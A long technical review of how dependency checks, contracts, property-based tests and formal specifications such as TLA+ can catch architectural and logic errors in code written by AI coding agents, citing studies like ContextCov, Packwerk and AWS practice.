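Speed is unlikely to be a problem. In Zhang's timings, dependency-cruiser took a median of 0.17 seconds on a package of 16 source files and 0.26 seconds on one of 33, so an agent could run it after every edit to a small package.

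### An empty list of violations

The formula also assumes that *E* contains every import. If the check misses a forbidden import, that import cannot appear in *N*, and the report looks the same as it would for clean code.

Zhang tested how complete such a scan is by comparing the study's own checker with a separate reference program on 240 files from four open-source JavaScript and TypeScript projects. The reference program could fully resolve the dependencies of only 166 files (69%), and in those files the two programs agreed on all 713 dependencies. The study cannot establish whether the checker missed any dependencies in the other 74 files.

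The share of resolved files ranged from 13 of 60 in Fastify, a web server framework, to 59 of 60 in tRPC, a library for communication between programs. Zhang included 20 files from each project to stress the tools, so 69% is not an estimate for typical code.

An import statement is usually easy to find, but it is harder to work out which file it refers to. The file may not exist until the project is built, or its location may depend on how the packages were installed. TypeScript can also drop imports that a file uses only for types. When Zhang compiled five files containing 18 imports, one setting removed 13 of them and another kept all 18. So in these files, whether one module depends on another at runtime is partly determined by configuration.

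Other checkers are also incomplete. Ghimire and Damian cite a benchmark in which ten checkers reported an average of 77% of the dependencies in the test code.

A check is safer if it fails when it cannot account for part of the program. *ArchGuard-APR* (Feiz Deilami, 2026) describes a prototype that repairs bugs with language models and takes this approach. It labels an import it cannot resolve as unresolved, because omitting the import would make the modules look more independent than they are. It can also reject a whole report if a file belongs to no module in the plan.

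Whether this architectural information helps a model repair bugs is unknown. Feiz Deilami completed a comparison with and without it on only two bugs, and all four of the model's outputs were invalid patches, so their architecture could not affect the result.

### Turning written instructions into checks

Written rules still have to be turned into checks. *CONTEXTCOV* (Sharma, 2026) presents a system that uses language models to do this automatically. It splits an instruction file into separate rules and uses the headings above each one to determine its scope, so that "Use pytest" under "Backend" doesn't apply to the whole project. A model then writes a small program to check each rule. The program blocks forbidden commands before they run, searches the syntax tree for violations of code style rules, and searches the import graph for violations of many rules about structure. An agent that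 breaks a rule gets an error that names the rule and often suggests a fix.

Sharma tested GPT-5.2 on 300 reported problems from 12 Python projects under three conditions. In the first, the model had only the instruction file in its prompt. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 also compared each patch with the instructions and sent back comments. In the third, the comments came from ContextCov's checks instead. Both kinds of feedback could run for up to five rounds. By Sharma's measure, 88.3% of the final patches followed the instructions with ContextCov, 67.0% with the prompt alone and 50.3% with Claude's review.

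Sharma counted a patch as compliant if ContextCov's own checks found no violation in it. With ContextCov, the agent had up to five chances to satisfy the same checks that later scored its work, while in the other two conditions it never saw their results. The 88.3% is therefore good evidence that an agent can usually satisfy a check when it can read the errors, but weak evidence that the agent followed the written instructions better.

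Sharma also had the reviewing model judge the final patches. It found no fault with 30.1% of those written with ContextCov, almost the same as the 29.2% for those written with the prompt alone. The reviewing model can also be wrong, since it may flag things that the instructions allow. It approved 50.3% (151 of 300) of the patches written with its own feedback. ContextCov's checks approved exactly the same number, and the paper doesn't explain the match, so one of the two figures may be an error.

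The checks reported 5,435 violations in the projects' existing code. People examined a sample of 384 and judged 82.8% to be real, so about one report in six was a false alarm. The instruction files were also artificial, because a model had written them from the projects' documentation and settings.

The benchmark's own tests are a more independent measure because they are unrelated to ContextCov. The agent solved 172 problems (57.3%) with ContextCov, 159 (53.0%) with the prompt alone and 157 (52.3%) with the reviewing model. ContextCov led it to solve 22 problems that it failed with the prompt alone, and to fail 9 that it had solved. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.031) before correcting for the three such comparisons Sharma made. The average time per problem rose from 328 seconds to 422.

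This suggests the checks did no harm and may have helped a little, but it doesn't show that the architectural checks were responsible for any improvement. Of ContextCov's 788 checks, 158 were programs that tested architectural rules. Most of the others concerned commands and code style, and telling an agent the right way to run a project's tests could easily help it fix a bug.

### Rules about imports and rules about intent

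Some instructions cannot become checks on the import graph. Sharma gives examples from VS Code's instruction file. The file describes layers, with a foundation called `base` at the bottom and the main application, `workbench`, at the top, and lists four subfolders of `workbench`. ContextCov can use the layers to derive a rule about imports, and the list to derive a rule that no new file may go directly into `workbench`. An ordinary program can check both rules.

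Another instruction forbids a component from using a different component's storage keys just to change that component. A storage key is the name under which a program saves a setting. Suppose the terminal component saves its font size under `terminal.integrated.fontSize`, and an agent working on the settings component writes a new value under that key. Both components are allowed to import the storage service, so the import graph is the same whether or not the agent breaks the rule. The key is ordinary text, so to catch the violation, a check would have to determine which component owns the key and why the agent changed its value.

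ContextCov gives rules like this to a language model, which reads the change and can warn about it but cannot block it. Because the warning depends on the model's judgment, it may be wrong and may vary between runs.

Sometimes programmers can change the design so that an ordinary program can check the rule. For example, the storage service could give each component its own object for saving settings, which adds the component's name to every key. The settings component could then reach the terminal's keys only by getting the terminal's object, which private fields and dependency rules could prevent. The programmers would still have to decide for themselves which settings the terminal should let others change.

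Even rules about imports are often too vague to check. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences that stated a dependency rule but could turn only 176 of them into checks. Some of the others named parts of the program that didn't correspond to any folder.

### Linters in a codebase written by agents

Such checks would seldom have caught an agent in the commits (saved sets of changes) that Ghimire and Damian studied. They examined 7,480 commits that touched code covered by a rule and confirmed new violations in 14, about one in 530. Agents had visibly helped with 1,728 of the commits, and 5 of these (0.29%) broke a rule, compared with 9 of the others (0.16%). The difference is not statistically significant, and the researchers estimate that they would need about 54,000 commits to detect a difference of this size reliably.

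Even one violation in several hundred commits can matter, because agents can produce commits quickly and copy what they find. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that had the company's coding agent, Codex, write every line of an internal product. In five months the product grew to about a million lines, and the team merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes. Codex repeated patterns already in the code, including poor ones. At first, the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their time, cleaning up, but they could not keep pace.

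They then turned their preferences into rules that a program could enforce. The code for each business area has six layers, from type definitions to the user interface, and each layer may depend on others only in a fixed direction. Features that every area needs, such as logging in, enter through a single interface. Custom linters, which Codex also wrote, and tests of the program's structure reject code that breaks these rules. The linters' error messages include repair instructions for the agent. Other linters limit file size and enforce naming conventions. Background agents regularly look for departures from the team's rules and propose small repairs. Lopopolo writes that companies usually postpone such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that teams working with agents need it early.

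Teams wrote many of these rules after an engineer noticed a poor pattern in a review or a bug report. The rules make later instances of a design mistake immediate errors, which is very useful when an agent would otherwise copy the mistake into every new file. They don't help anyone discover the first instance sooner.

Lopopolo's account does not compare the project with a similar one that lacked these linters, or report how often the linters caught anything. Böckeler (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out in *Harness Engineering* that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. She also finds too little detail on how the team verified that the product behaved correctly. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the architecture of such a program will stay coherent over several years.

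The OpenAI team also started with an empty repository, so it could introduce rules before there was much code to break them. Böckeler doubts that the approach would always be worth the effort in an old codebase, where a new analysis tool can overwhelm developers with alerts.

### What Packwerk did to Shopify's design

Shopify, which runs software for online shops, tried dependency checks on its main program, an old codebase with over 2.8 million lines of Ruby. A team there released Packwerk, a dependency checker for Ruby, in 2020 and later assessed the results in *A Packwerk Retrospective* (2024). Developers divide the code into packages and declare which packages may depend on which, with no circular dependencies. Packwerk reports references that the declarations don't allow. It can record existing violations in a to-do file so that developers see errors only for new ones.

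The first difficulty was choosing the packages. Shopify had sorted its code by areas of commerce, such as delivery and checkouts, and developers tended to place code according to its name. They put "shop billing settings" in the billing package, but that code also recorded whether a shop was fraudulent, which the program has to check for any request to any shop. Packwerk treated references to it from outside billing as violations, although the references were necessary and the code was in the wrong package. The team eventually moved the code to the base of the program, where every other part could use it. Across the codebase, the to-do files were enormous and grew with each new feature.

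Removing a forbidden reference could also make the code worse. A common method is to have the other package register an object when the program starts, and then call whatever object is registered. Packwerk reports no violation because the code no longer names the other package, but the code still depends on that package, and a reader has to search for the code that runs. Shopify found that such changes often made its code harder to understand.

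An early version of Packwerk also let developers make parts of a package public by putting them in a separate folder. This led to a lot of poorly documented public code that nobody had meant to make public. Developers also focused on designing these interfaces and paid less attention to whether one package should depend on the other at all. The team removed the feature in version 3.0.

The team tested how reliable a clean report was by creating a small package of basic code that was supposed to depend on nothing else in the program. After a lot of work, they got Packwerk to report no violations, but the program failed to start with only this package loaded. Start-up files contained dependencies that Packwerk didn't examine, and some code was loaded in a way that Packwerk couldn't track. Once the program started, the package's own tests uncovered further problems. Isolating this one package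 took many months. The team then added the isolated tests to its automatic checks, where they would fail if they ran code that needed a new hidden dependency.

The team discovered that Packwerk didn't clear old entries from a to-do file after developers had fixed every violation in it. Hardly anyone had noticed in the years since the release, which suggested to the team that nobody had ever finished a whole file. A list that is only allowed to shrink keeps violations from increasing, but it doesn't give developers a reason to fix the existing ones.

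Packwerk could not tell whether a violation came from a bad reference or a bad plan, so Shopify advises developers to ask which it is before they fix it. That judgment may stay with people for some time. In *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026), 22 practitioners and researchers broadly agreed that writing architectural rules for agents to follow is a human task. This is only an opinion, and most of those who stated their job were academics, but Shopify's experience shows how important it is to get the rules right.

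Shopify considered removing Packwerk but kept it, and the tool has proved useful for blocking new dependencies in the base layer. The team had no doubt that every other part of the program should be allowed to depend on that layer, and that the layer should depend on none of them.

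## What do contracts and property-based tests catch that types miss?

Ordinary type checkers and dependency checks would accept a program that refunds £120 on a £100 payment. Contracts and property-based tests can catch this mistake because they compare the amounts while the program runs. They can also check rules about earlier events, but somebody has to state the right rule. Coding agents can now write property-based tests that find real bugs in single libraries, but there is much less evidence about rules that span modules.

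### Preconditions, postconditions and class invariants

*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) compares a function call to hiring a courier. The client must provide a parcel of no more than five kilograms and pay 100 francs, and the courier must then deliver it within four hours. If the parcel is too heavy, the courier doesn't have to deliver it.

In a program, the client is the code that makes the call (the caller) and the supplier is the function it calls. Their contract can contain three kinds of condition:

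- A precondition must hold when the call starts.
- A postcondition must hold when the function returns.
- A class invariant must hold for an object whenever code outside its class can use it. A class defines a kind of object and the functions that work on it.

In Eiffel, the language Meyer designed around contracts, the shop's refund function could look like this:

```eiffel
refund (amount: INTEGER)
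    require
        amount > 0
        amount <= paid - refunded
    do
        refunded := refunded + amount
    ensure
        refunded = old refunded + amount
    end

invariant
    refunded <= paid
```

`require` introduces the precondition and `ensure` introduces the postcondition. `old refunded` means the refunded total before the call. The class invariant at the end is rule 4. An ordinary type signature would contain only the first line, which allows any integer.

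### Which module is at fault?

A failed contract also shows which code to fix. According to Meyer, a broken precondition is a bug in the caller and a broken postcondition is a bug in the function. The Eiffel tutorial treats a broken invariant as the function's fault too.

Suppose the orders module requests two refunds of £60 on a £100 payment. The second call breaks the precondition because only £40 is left, so the mistake is in the orders module. Without a contract, the first sign of the mistake might be a customer who has been refunded £120, and the programmers of each module could reasonably think the other module should have checked the total. A coding agent would be no better able to tell which file to edit.

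Which module has the bug depends on how the programmers divided the work. If the precondition were only `amount <= paid`, both calls would satisfy it and the second would break the class invariant instead. The bug would then be in payments, because its contract would require it to handle any refund up to the full payment. Meyer accepts both styles and recommends whichever makes the whole program simplest, but he wants only one side to be responsible for each condition. He argues that checking everything on both sides adds code that can itself go wrong. So to write a contract between two modules, their programmers have to agree on which side is responsible for each condition, when they might otherwise have made different assumptions without noticing.

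Contracts are for agreements between modules, so the Eiffel tutorial recommends an ordinary `if` to handle bad user input, such as an employee entering too large a refund. Run-time monitoring of contracts is also optional, so a shop that turns it off in its live system needs another check on refunds.

### Generators, properties and shrinking

A contract reports an error only when a run violates it. If every test in the shop's suite makes a single refund, none will reveal that two refunds can together exceed the payment.

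In 2000, Claessen and Hughes introduced QuickCheck, a Haskell library that searches for such runs. Hypothesis is the best-known equivalent for Python. With either library, the programmer writes a generator, which produces random inputs of a suitable kind, and a property, which should hold for all of them. The library runs the code on many inputs, and if one breaks the property, it looks for a smaller input that still does, a step called shrinking.

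Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, express the claim under test as a formula. For a program *f*, a precondition *pre* and a property *P*, it is:

`for every input x: if pre(x), then P(x, f(x))`

A precondition has the same role in a property-based test as in a contract. It defines which inputs the program must handle, so a failure on a generated input that violates it is usually a false alarm.

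The property has to be strong enough to exclude wrong results. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting function that loses duplicates, turning the list 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3. The output is in order, so a test that checks only the order would pass. A test that also checks that each element appears as many times in the output as in the input would fail once the generator produced a list with a duplicate.

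### Two refunds of £60

This Python version of the shop's refund code contains a mistake:

```python
class PaymentRecord:
    def __init__(self, paid):
        self.paid = paid
        self.refunded = 0

    def refund(self, amount):
        if amount > self.paid:     # ignores earlier refunds
            raise RefundTooLarge()
        self.refunded += amount
```

It compares each refund with the payment but never compares their sum. A programmer might test it with a refund of £60 on a £100 payment, which should succeed, and one of £150, which should fail. Both tests pass. A property-based test of rule 4 tries whole lists of refunds:

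```python
@given(paid=integers(1, 1000),
       amounts=lists(integers(1, 1000)))
def test_refunds_never_exceed_payment(paid, amounts):
    record = PaymentRecord(paid)
    for amount in amounts:
        try:
            record.refund(amount)
        except RefundTooLarge:
            pass                   # the code may refuse a refund
    assert record.refunded <= record.paid
```

The two lines starting with `@given` are the generator, and the last line is the property. Suppose Hypothesis generates a payment of 100 and refunds of 60 and 60. The code accepts both refunds, and the test fails because 120 is more than 100. Shrinking could then go like this:

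1. Remove one refund. The total is now 60, so the test passes, and Hypothesis puts the refund back.
2. Lower the payment to 60. The code still accepts both refunds and the test still fails, so Hypothesis keeps the change.
3. Lower all three numbers to 1. The total is 2 and the payment is 1, so the test still fails.

Hypothesis reports a payment of 1 with refunds of 1 and 1, the smallest values the generator allows. The bug is easy to see here because each refund is acceptable alone, but together they exceed the payment. If Hypothesis lowered only one number at a time, it could get stuck at a payment of 60 with refunds of 1 and 60. Good shrinkers therefore also try changing several numbers together.

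An ordinary integer type can't catch this mistake, because the signature of `refund` describes only one call. The `RefundAmount` type suggested earlier wouldn't help if the payments module made the same faulty comparison before constructing one. A refinement type could catch it only if its condition included previous refunds. The property-based test needs only the rule and a way to generate refunds.

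### Sequences of operations

Hypothesis can also generate sequences of different operations. For the shop, these could be placing an order, paying for it, refunding it in full and shipping it. Whenever an order ships, the test checks that it has been paid for and not refunded.

Suppose the refund function updates the refunded total but leaves the order marked as paid in the database. Hypothesis might find a failing sequence of 15 operations and shrink it to four: place, pay, refund, ship. Separate tests of the payments and shipping modules could all pass, because payments returned the right amount and shipping sent an order marked as paid. Only a test that runs both modules can show that they break rule 2 together.

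Somebody still has to think to include refunds among the operations, because a test that only placed, paid for and shipped orders would never find the bug.

### What a passing run shows

If each generated input has probability *p* of exposing a bug, and the inputs are independent, the chance that *N* inputs all miss it is:

`(1 - p)^N`

Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. If one input in ten triggers a bug, a run will almost certainly find it. If only one in a hundred does, the run will miss the bug 37% of the time, and if only one in a thousand does, 90% of the time. A passing run is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the property holds for every input.

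Running a property-based test on more inputs often adds little. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) made small deliberate changes to the code of 40 projects to see which tests would detect them. Of the faults that property-based tests found when given more inputs, 76% appeared within the first 20 inputs.

The choice of inputs can matter more than their number. Suppose the shop's generator produced payments of at least £1,000 and at most five refunds of up to £100 each. The refunds could never total more than £500, so the test would pass however many times it ran. Another test might discard every case in which the refunds add up to more than the payment, because no customer should ask for that, and so discard the inputs that reveal the bug. Jing and colleagues examined a sample of bugs that agents' property-based tests had missed. Wrong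 ranges, as in the first test, accounted for 31% of them, and harmful filters, as in the second, accounted for another 31%.

Ravi and Coblenz found that each property-based test caught about 50 times as many deliberately introduced faults as the average unit test, which typically checks one small piece of code on chosen examples. The comparison is per test, so a project wouldn't necessarily find 50 times as many bugs by switching. One property-based test checks many examples and usually takes more thought to write. Some of the most effective properties were very simple, such as checking which errors the code raises or whether a result has the right type.

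### Can agents find the properties?

Programmers often find it hard to think of good properties, so researchers have tried using language models to generate them. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran an agent using Claude Opus 4.1 on 933 modules from 100 popular Python packages. For each module, the agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties supported by what it read, and wrote Hypothesis tests for them. It then examined each failure and reported those it classified as real bugs.

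The agent produced 984 reports. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50 and judged 56% valid (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%), with 32% both valid and worth reporting to the package's developers. The share of valid reports among all 984 is probably lower, because they took the sample from the 80% that the model had scored highest. Scoring helped identify the best reports, as 18 of the 21 with top marks under a later scoring scheme were valid.

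One of the bugs was in a library for Amazon's cloud service, in a function that was supposed to split a dictionary (a table of names and values) into chunks. The agent tested whether joining the chunks would restore the original and found that the function kept returning the first chunk. The developers merged a fix. In another case, the agent assumed that a type called `LookupDict` should behave like a normal dictionary, but its maintainer had already explained that it wasn't meant to. The two reviewers often disagreed at first, which suggests that people also find it hard to tell whether something is a bug without knowing what the developers intended.

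Maaz and colleagues could check the bugs their agent reported but not count the ones it missed. Jing and colleagues measured missed bugs by inserting 365 bugs into 40 Python libraries, grouped into 100 problems. Ordinary random inputs would rarely trigger these bugs, and the libraries' existing tests all still passed. A test counted as finding a bug if it failed with the bug present and passed after the researchers removed the bug.

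They gave each model two prompts. The open-ended one asked for a test that fails on the current library. The other told the agent to use Hypothesis, explained common kinds of property, and asked for at least five tests covering the documentation. These are the average shares of the bugs found:

| Model | Open-ended prompt | Property prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | +6.7 |
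| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | +41.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | +24.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% | +5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% | +6.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | -3.2 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% | +20.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 31.4% | 54.3% | +22.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | -8.0 |

The jump in Opus 4.8's score is weak evidence about its skill at writing properties. With the open-ended prompt, it found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but then stopped, typically after writing two tests. A shorter prompt that told it to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documentation, without explaining the kinds of property, also raised its score to about 81%. The score probably rose because the model was now told to be thorough. Weaker models also benefited from the explanation.

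No agent in Jing and colleagues' study found more than 83.4% of the bugs. Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven PBT*, later found 88% of the same bugs with one method and 85% with another, using a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and a different set-up. These figures don't estimate the share of bugs that agents would find in general, because Jing and colleagues chose bugs that a property-based test could find, and removed or redesigned problems that two of the models had solved completely in a trial.

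### Behaviour that the output doesn't show

Python libraries are easy to test because a test can call their functions directly. Naziri and colleagues tried a slightly modified version of Maaz and colleagues' agent, using Claude Opus 5, on ten programs in five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers and engines that run language models. Many of these programs take text in their own language, such as database queries.

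The researchers reported 180 bugs. Maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected three, and the rest were awaiting an answer. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new. Maintainers rejected few partly because the researchers read and reproduced every bug before reporting it. In a separate sample of 30 raw test failures, only nine were real bugs.

Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, hangs or similar failures. The others were wrong results, which a program can produce without an error message. One example is in cronie, which runs jobs on a schedule. According to its manual, `*/2` in the weekday field means every second day from Sunday. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the manual's rules and compared its answers with the program's on generated schedules. For a period starting on a Sunday, the program listed a job for midnight on Monday, although that rule excludes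 Monday.

Some documented behaviour is much harder to test because it doesn't appear in the output. Cronie's manual explains which lines of a schedule file are settings and which are jobs, but the program doesn't print how it classified a line. The agent got around this by using cronie's unrelated limit of 1,000 settings. Its test wrote that many settings and then added the line in question. If cronie reported an error, it had treated the line as a setting. Naziri and colleagues conclude that such tests need either this kind of extra knowledge or a way to expose the program's internal decisions.

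Rule 3 has the same difficulty. The shop's parcel labels look the same whichever module queries the database, so that rule still needs a dependency check.

### Rules that span several modules

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about cross-module invariants. Maaz and colleagues' agent could relate several functions, but it examined one module at a time. The hardest bugs in PBT-Bench require a sequence of calls to the same library. Naziri and colleagues ran whole programs, but each test focused on one feature.

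Shukla and colleagues came closer by testing 25 complete applications that coding agents had built from written product requirements. They compared two ways for Claude Opus 5 to choose properties. One agent saw only the code, so it tested the intended behavior it inferred from the code. The other wrote down invariants from the requirements before opening the code, then read the code to look for inputs that might break them.

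| | Properties from the code | Properties from the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 1,384 | 566 |
| Candidate bugs found | 113 | 126 |
| Found by this method only | 43 | 56 |
| Of those, errors in logic or in how data changes over time | 31% | 61% |
| Of those, errors in handling input | 49% | 16% |

Together, the two methods found 169 different candidate bugs, but only 70 were found by both. One of those 70 was in a chat application with two copies of a permission rule. The server used one copy to check whether a member could remove another, and the user interface used the other to decide whether to show the remove button. The requirements and the server's copy allowed members to remove others of equal rank, but the interface's copy didn't.

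The agent that saw only the code tested whether the two copies agreed. The test correctly failed, but the agent's suggested repair would have changed the server, the copy that followed the requirements. A failed test of agreement between two modules shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. Here the requirements showed which copy was wrong, much as a contract shows whether the caller or the function is at fault.

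Another bug resembled a violation of rule 5. When two people saved changes to the same branch in a code storage application at the same moment, the application reported both saves as successful, but one change then disappeared from the history. The agent with the requirements found this by running two to five writers in parallel and checking that every accepted change was still there. The other agent also tested simultaneous operations, but only where the code's documentation mentioned them.

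Reading the code first also had advantages. In an events application, the registration form checked a username exactly as the user typed it, but the code that stored it converted some characters to a standard form. Users whose names contained those characters couldn't log in afterwards. The requirements didn't mention the conversion, so only someone who had read both pieces of code would know to test whether they treated usernames the same way.

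The applications came without a list of known bugs, so another copy of Claude Opus 5 judged the failing tests without knowing which agent had written each one. The researchers checked 25 of the bugs it identified and agreed that all were real. The two agents also had different prompts, so the source of the properties may not explain all of the difference. Shukla and colleagues didn't count how many bugs crossed module boundaries. They also tested finished applications, so their results don't show how much earlier an agent would notice a broken rule if it had such tests while building the program.

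### Does a broken property help a model repair its code?

*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of describing the same failure to a model. The first was a failed example, with the input, the expected output and the actual output. The second described the failure as a violation of a general property, such as that a sorted list must never decrease. On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, 28.1% of solutions were correct before any repair. One repair attempt raised this to 32.0% with the example and 36.2% with the property.

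The property roughly doubled the improvement, from 3.9 points to 8.1. It also gave the model more information than an example, which shows only that one answer is wrong and leaves the model to work out the rule. Because a property states the rule, a wrong one could mislead the model, so He and colleagues' full system discarded any property that contradicted the examples supplied with the problem.

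Short failing inputs helped too, which suggests that shrinking is useful for models as well as people. Averaged over three models, feedback with the shortest failing input raised the score on easy LiveCodeBench problems by 13.2 points, compared with 9.1 for the longest. On SWE-bench's repository tasks, the gains were only 3.7 and 3.2 points, respectively.

The full system writes properties, searches for inputs that break them and allows up to five repairs. He et al. report that it fixed 1.4 to 1.6 times as many faulty programs as the strongest debugging methods they compared it with. On SWE-bench with Claude Sonnet 4, it solved 70.2% of the tasks, compared with 65.5% for SWE-agent alone. Most of the other tests used short exercises and contest problems, which have no module boundaries and so can't test that part of a design.

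He and colleagues also measured the effect of inserting the property checks into programs before repairing anything. The share of programs that passed stayed at 64.4%, since the checks didn't correct any mistakes. But the share that ran normally and gave a wrong answer fell from 25.3% to 12.6%, because many of these programs now stopped with an error that identified the broken property. The checks missed the remaining wrong answers, about half of the original number. After the model used the reported errors to make repairs, 74.5% of the programs passed.

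## How far can formal specifications and proofs reach?

A property-based test covers only the inputs that its generator produces. Because a formal specification has an exact mathematical meaning, a tool can use it to check every case within stated limits.

Programmers can write such a specification as a small model of a design before any code exists, and have a tool search it for states that break a rule. Checking a model gives earlier feedback on a design than any tool described so far. Programmers can also specify real code and have a tool check a proof that the code meets the specification. Proofs come later and take more work, but they cover every input. Neither method checks anything the specification leaves out.

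### Two workers and one paid order

Rule 5 forbids two workers from both shipping the same order. Suppose each worker reads the order's status and then, if it was "paid", ships the parcel and changes the status to "shipped". The specification language TLA+, which Leslie Lamport developed, can describe this design in a few lines:

```
Init ==
    /\ status = "paid"
    /\ step = [w \in Workers |-> "start"]
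    /\ parcels = 0

Read(w) ==
    /\ step[w] = "start"
    /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![w] =
                  IF status = "paid" THEN "ready" ELSE "done"]
    /\ UNCHANGED <<status, parcels>>

Ship(w) ==
    /\ step[w] = "ready"
    /\ status' = "shipped"
    /\ parcels' = parcels + 1
    /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![w] = "done"]

Next == \E w \in Workers : Read(w) \/ Ship(w)

AtMostOneParcel == parcels <= 1
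```

`Init` describes the starting state. The actions `Read` and `Ship` each change the state in one indivisible step. A name with a prime, such as `status'`, stands for the variable's value after the step. `Next` allows any worker to take any action whose first line is true at that moment. The last line is rule 5, written as an invariant.

With two workers, A and B, the steps can happen in six orders:

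| First | Second | Third | Fourth | Parcels sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reads | A ships | B reads | B stops | 1 |
| A reads | B reads | A ships | B ships | 2 |
| A reads | B reads | B ships | A ships | 2 |
| B reads | A reads | A ships | B ships | 2 |
| B reads | A reads | B ships | A ships | 2 |
| B reads | B ships | A reads | A stops | 1 |

In four of the six possible interleavings, the workers ship the order twice because both read "paid" before either ships. An ordinary test could easily miss this, since a worker may take only a few milliseconds between reading and shipping.

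A model checker doesn't depend on timing. TLC, the usual one for TLA+, starts from `Init`, tries every action that could come next, and repeats this from each new state. When it reaches a state with two parcels, it stops and prints a counterexample, which shows one of the four faulty orders and the variables' values after each step.

To remove the fault, the programmers can make the read and the change a single step:

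```
Claim(w) ==
    /\ step[w] = "start"
    /\ IF status = "paid"
       THEN /\ status' = "shipping"
            /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![w] = "ready"]
       ELSE /\ status' = status
            /\ step' = [step EXCEPT ![w] = "done"]
    /\ parcels' = parcels
```

If `Claim` replaces `Read`, only the first worker to claim the order finds it "paid", so only that worker ships it. TLC then finds no state with two parcels.

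This is feedback on an interface. If the storage module offers separate functions to read and set a status, callers can easily write the faulty version, so the module should instead offer a single function that claims an order. The programmers learn this before they build the module, so they have no callers to repair.

The programmers can then ask what happens if a worker crashes after claiming an order. The invariant still holds, but the order stays at "shipping" forever and the customer gets nothing. This breaks a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually, whereas Rule 5 is a safety property, which rules out bad states. If the programmers let a second worker take over an order that has been "shipping" for an hour, TLC will find a new counterexample, in which the first worker was only slow and both workers ship the order. The programmers then have to choose between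 risking a lost order, risking a duplicate, and adding something to the design that prevents both.

### Keeping a model small enough to search

The first version of the two-worker model has only ten reachable states, but the number grows very quickly as a model gets larger, a problem programmers call state explosion. If an order can have five statuses, ten orders have 5^10 combinations of statuses, or about 9.8 million, before counting what the workers are doing. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that TLC visited 393 million distinct states for one module of CometBFT, a program that keeps copies of a ledger in agreement.

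Programmers therefore check the rule with only a few workers and orders, and leave out details it doesn't depend on, such as customers' addresses. The tool for Alloy, a specification language suited to rules about how things relate to each other, similarly searches every arrangement up to a size the programmer sets.

Small models can still reveal many bugs. Half of the counterexamples Cheng and colleagues obtained from model checking had nine steps or fewer. This is partly due to the limits of their searches, since a bug that needs 50 steps is much harder to find.

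A search with two workers also doesn't show whether three could break the rule. Programmers can settle this for any number of workers by writing a proof about the model and checking it with the TLA+ Proof System. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can prove a claim about a system's specification or find a counterexample. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 44.3% of the problems and GPT-6 Astra on 42.9%, with three attempts at each. GPT-6.1 Sol's proofs averaged about 500 lines.

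### Amazon's experience with checking designs

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, have used formal specifications and model checking on difficult designs since 2011, according to *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015). A decade later, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai) reports that as more teams adopted these methods, many engineers found the specification language TLA+ hard to learn because it resembles mathematics more than programming. AWS now also uses P, a language that describes a system as state machines that send each other messages.

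One team used P when it changed the storage service S3 so that a read always returns the latest write. The change affected several parts of the index that S3 uses to find stored data, and the model helped the team remove several design bugs early. Another team modelled how the Aurora database commits a transaction across several machines. Using the model, the team found a way to commit in one and a half network round trips instead of two without losing any safety property.

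Some of the benefit comes from writing the specification, before any tool checks it. Brooker and Desai write that specifying a protocol formally forces engineers to think in a structured way, and so to understand the problem better. Results from Specula, an agent system that Cheng and colleagues built to model existing code, give some support for this. Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 49 of them while agents were reading and modelling the code rather than through model checking.

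Some failures don't fit these models. Suppose the shop's payment provider slows down for a minute. Requests time out, so the shop's program sends them again, and the extra requests keep the provider overloaded after the original cause has gone. Brooker and Desai consider such failures one of the main causes of cloud outages, and say they don't fit neatly under safety or liveness. The earlier *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* said AWS engineers knew of no feasible way to predict severe slowdowns from a model. AWS now uses simulation to study them.

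These accounts come from engineers who support the methods. They show that model checking can find serious design bugs before a system is built. But Brooker and Desai don't compare these projects with similar ones that had no model, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Does the code match the model?

The shop's programmers could check the design with `Claim` and then write code that reads the status in one database query and changes it in another. The shop would still send two parcels, even though the model was right.

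Trace validation is one way to find such gaps. Programmers add logging to the code, run it, and check that the model allows each recorded sequence of steps. AWS built PObserve, a tool that checks logs from tests and live systems against P specifications. Like any run-time check, trace validation covers only the runs that happen.

A model that allows too much will also match the logs. If an agent fixed a mismatch by letting any worker ship at any time, every log would match. Specula therefore also runs TLC on the repaired model. In this example, TLC would report two parcels. In a model of Kudu, a data storage system, an agent made a server always overwrite the end of its log. The model matched the recorded runs, but TLC found that a delayed message could then erase an entry the servers had already committed.

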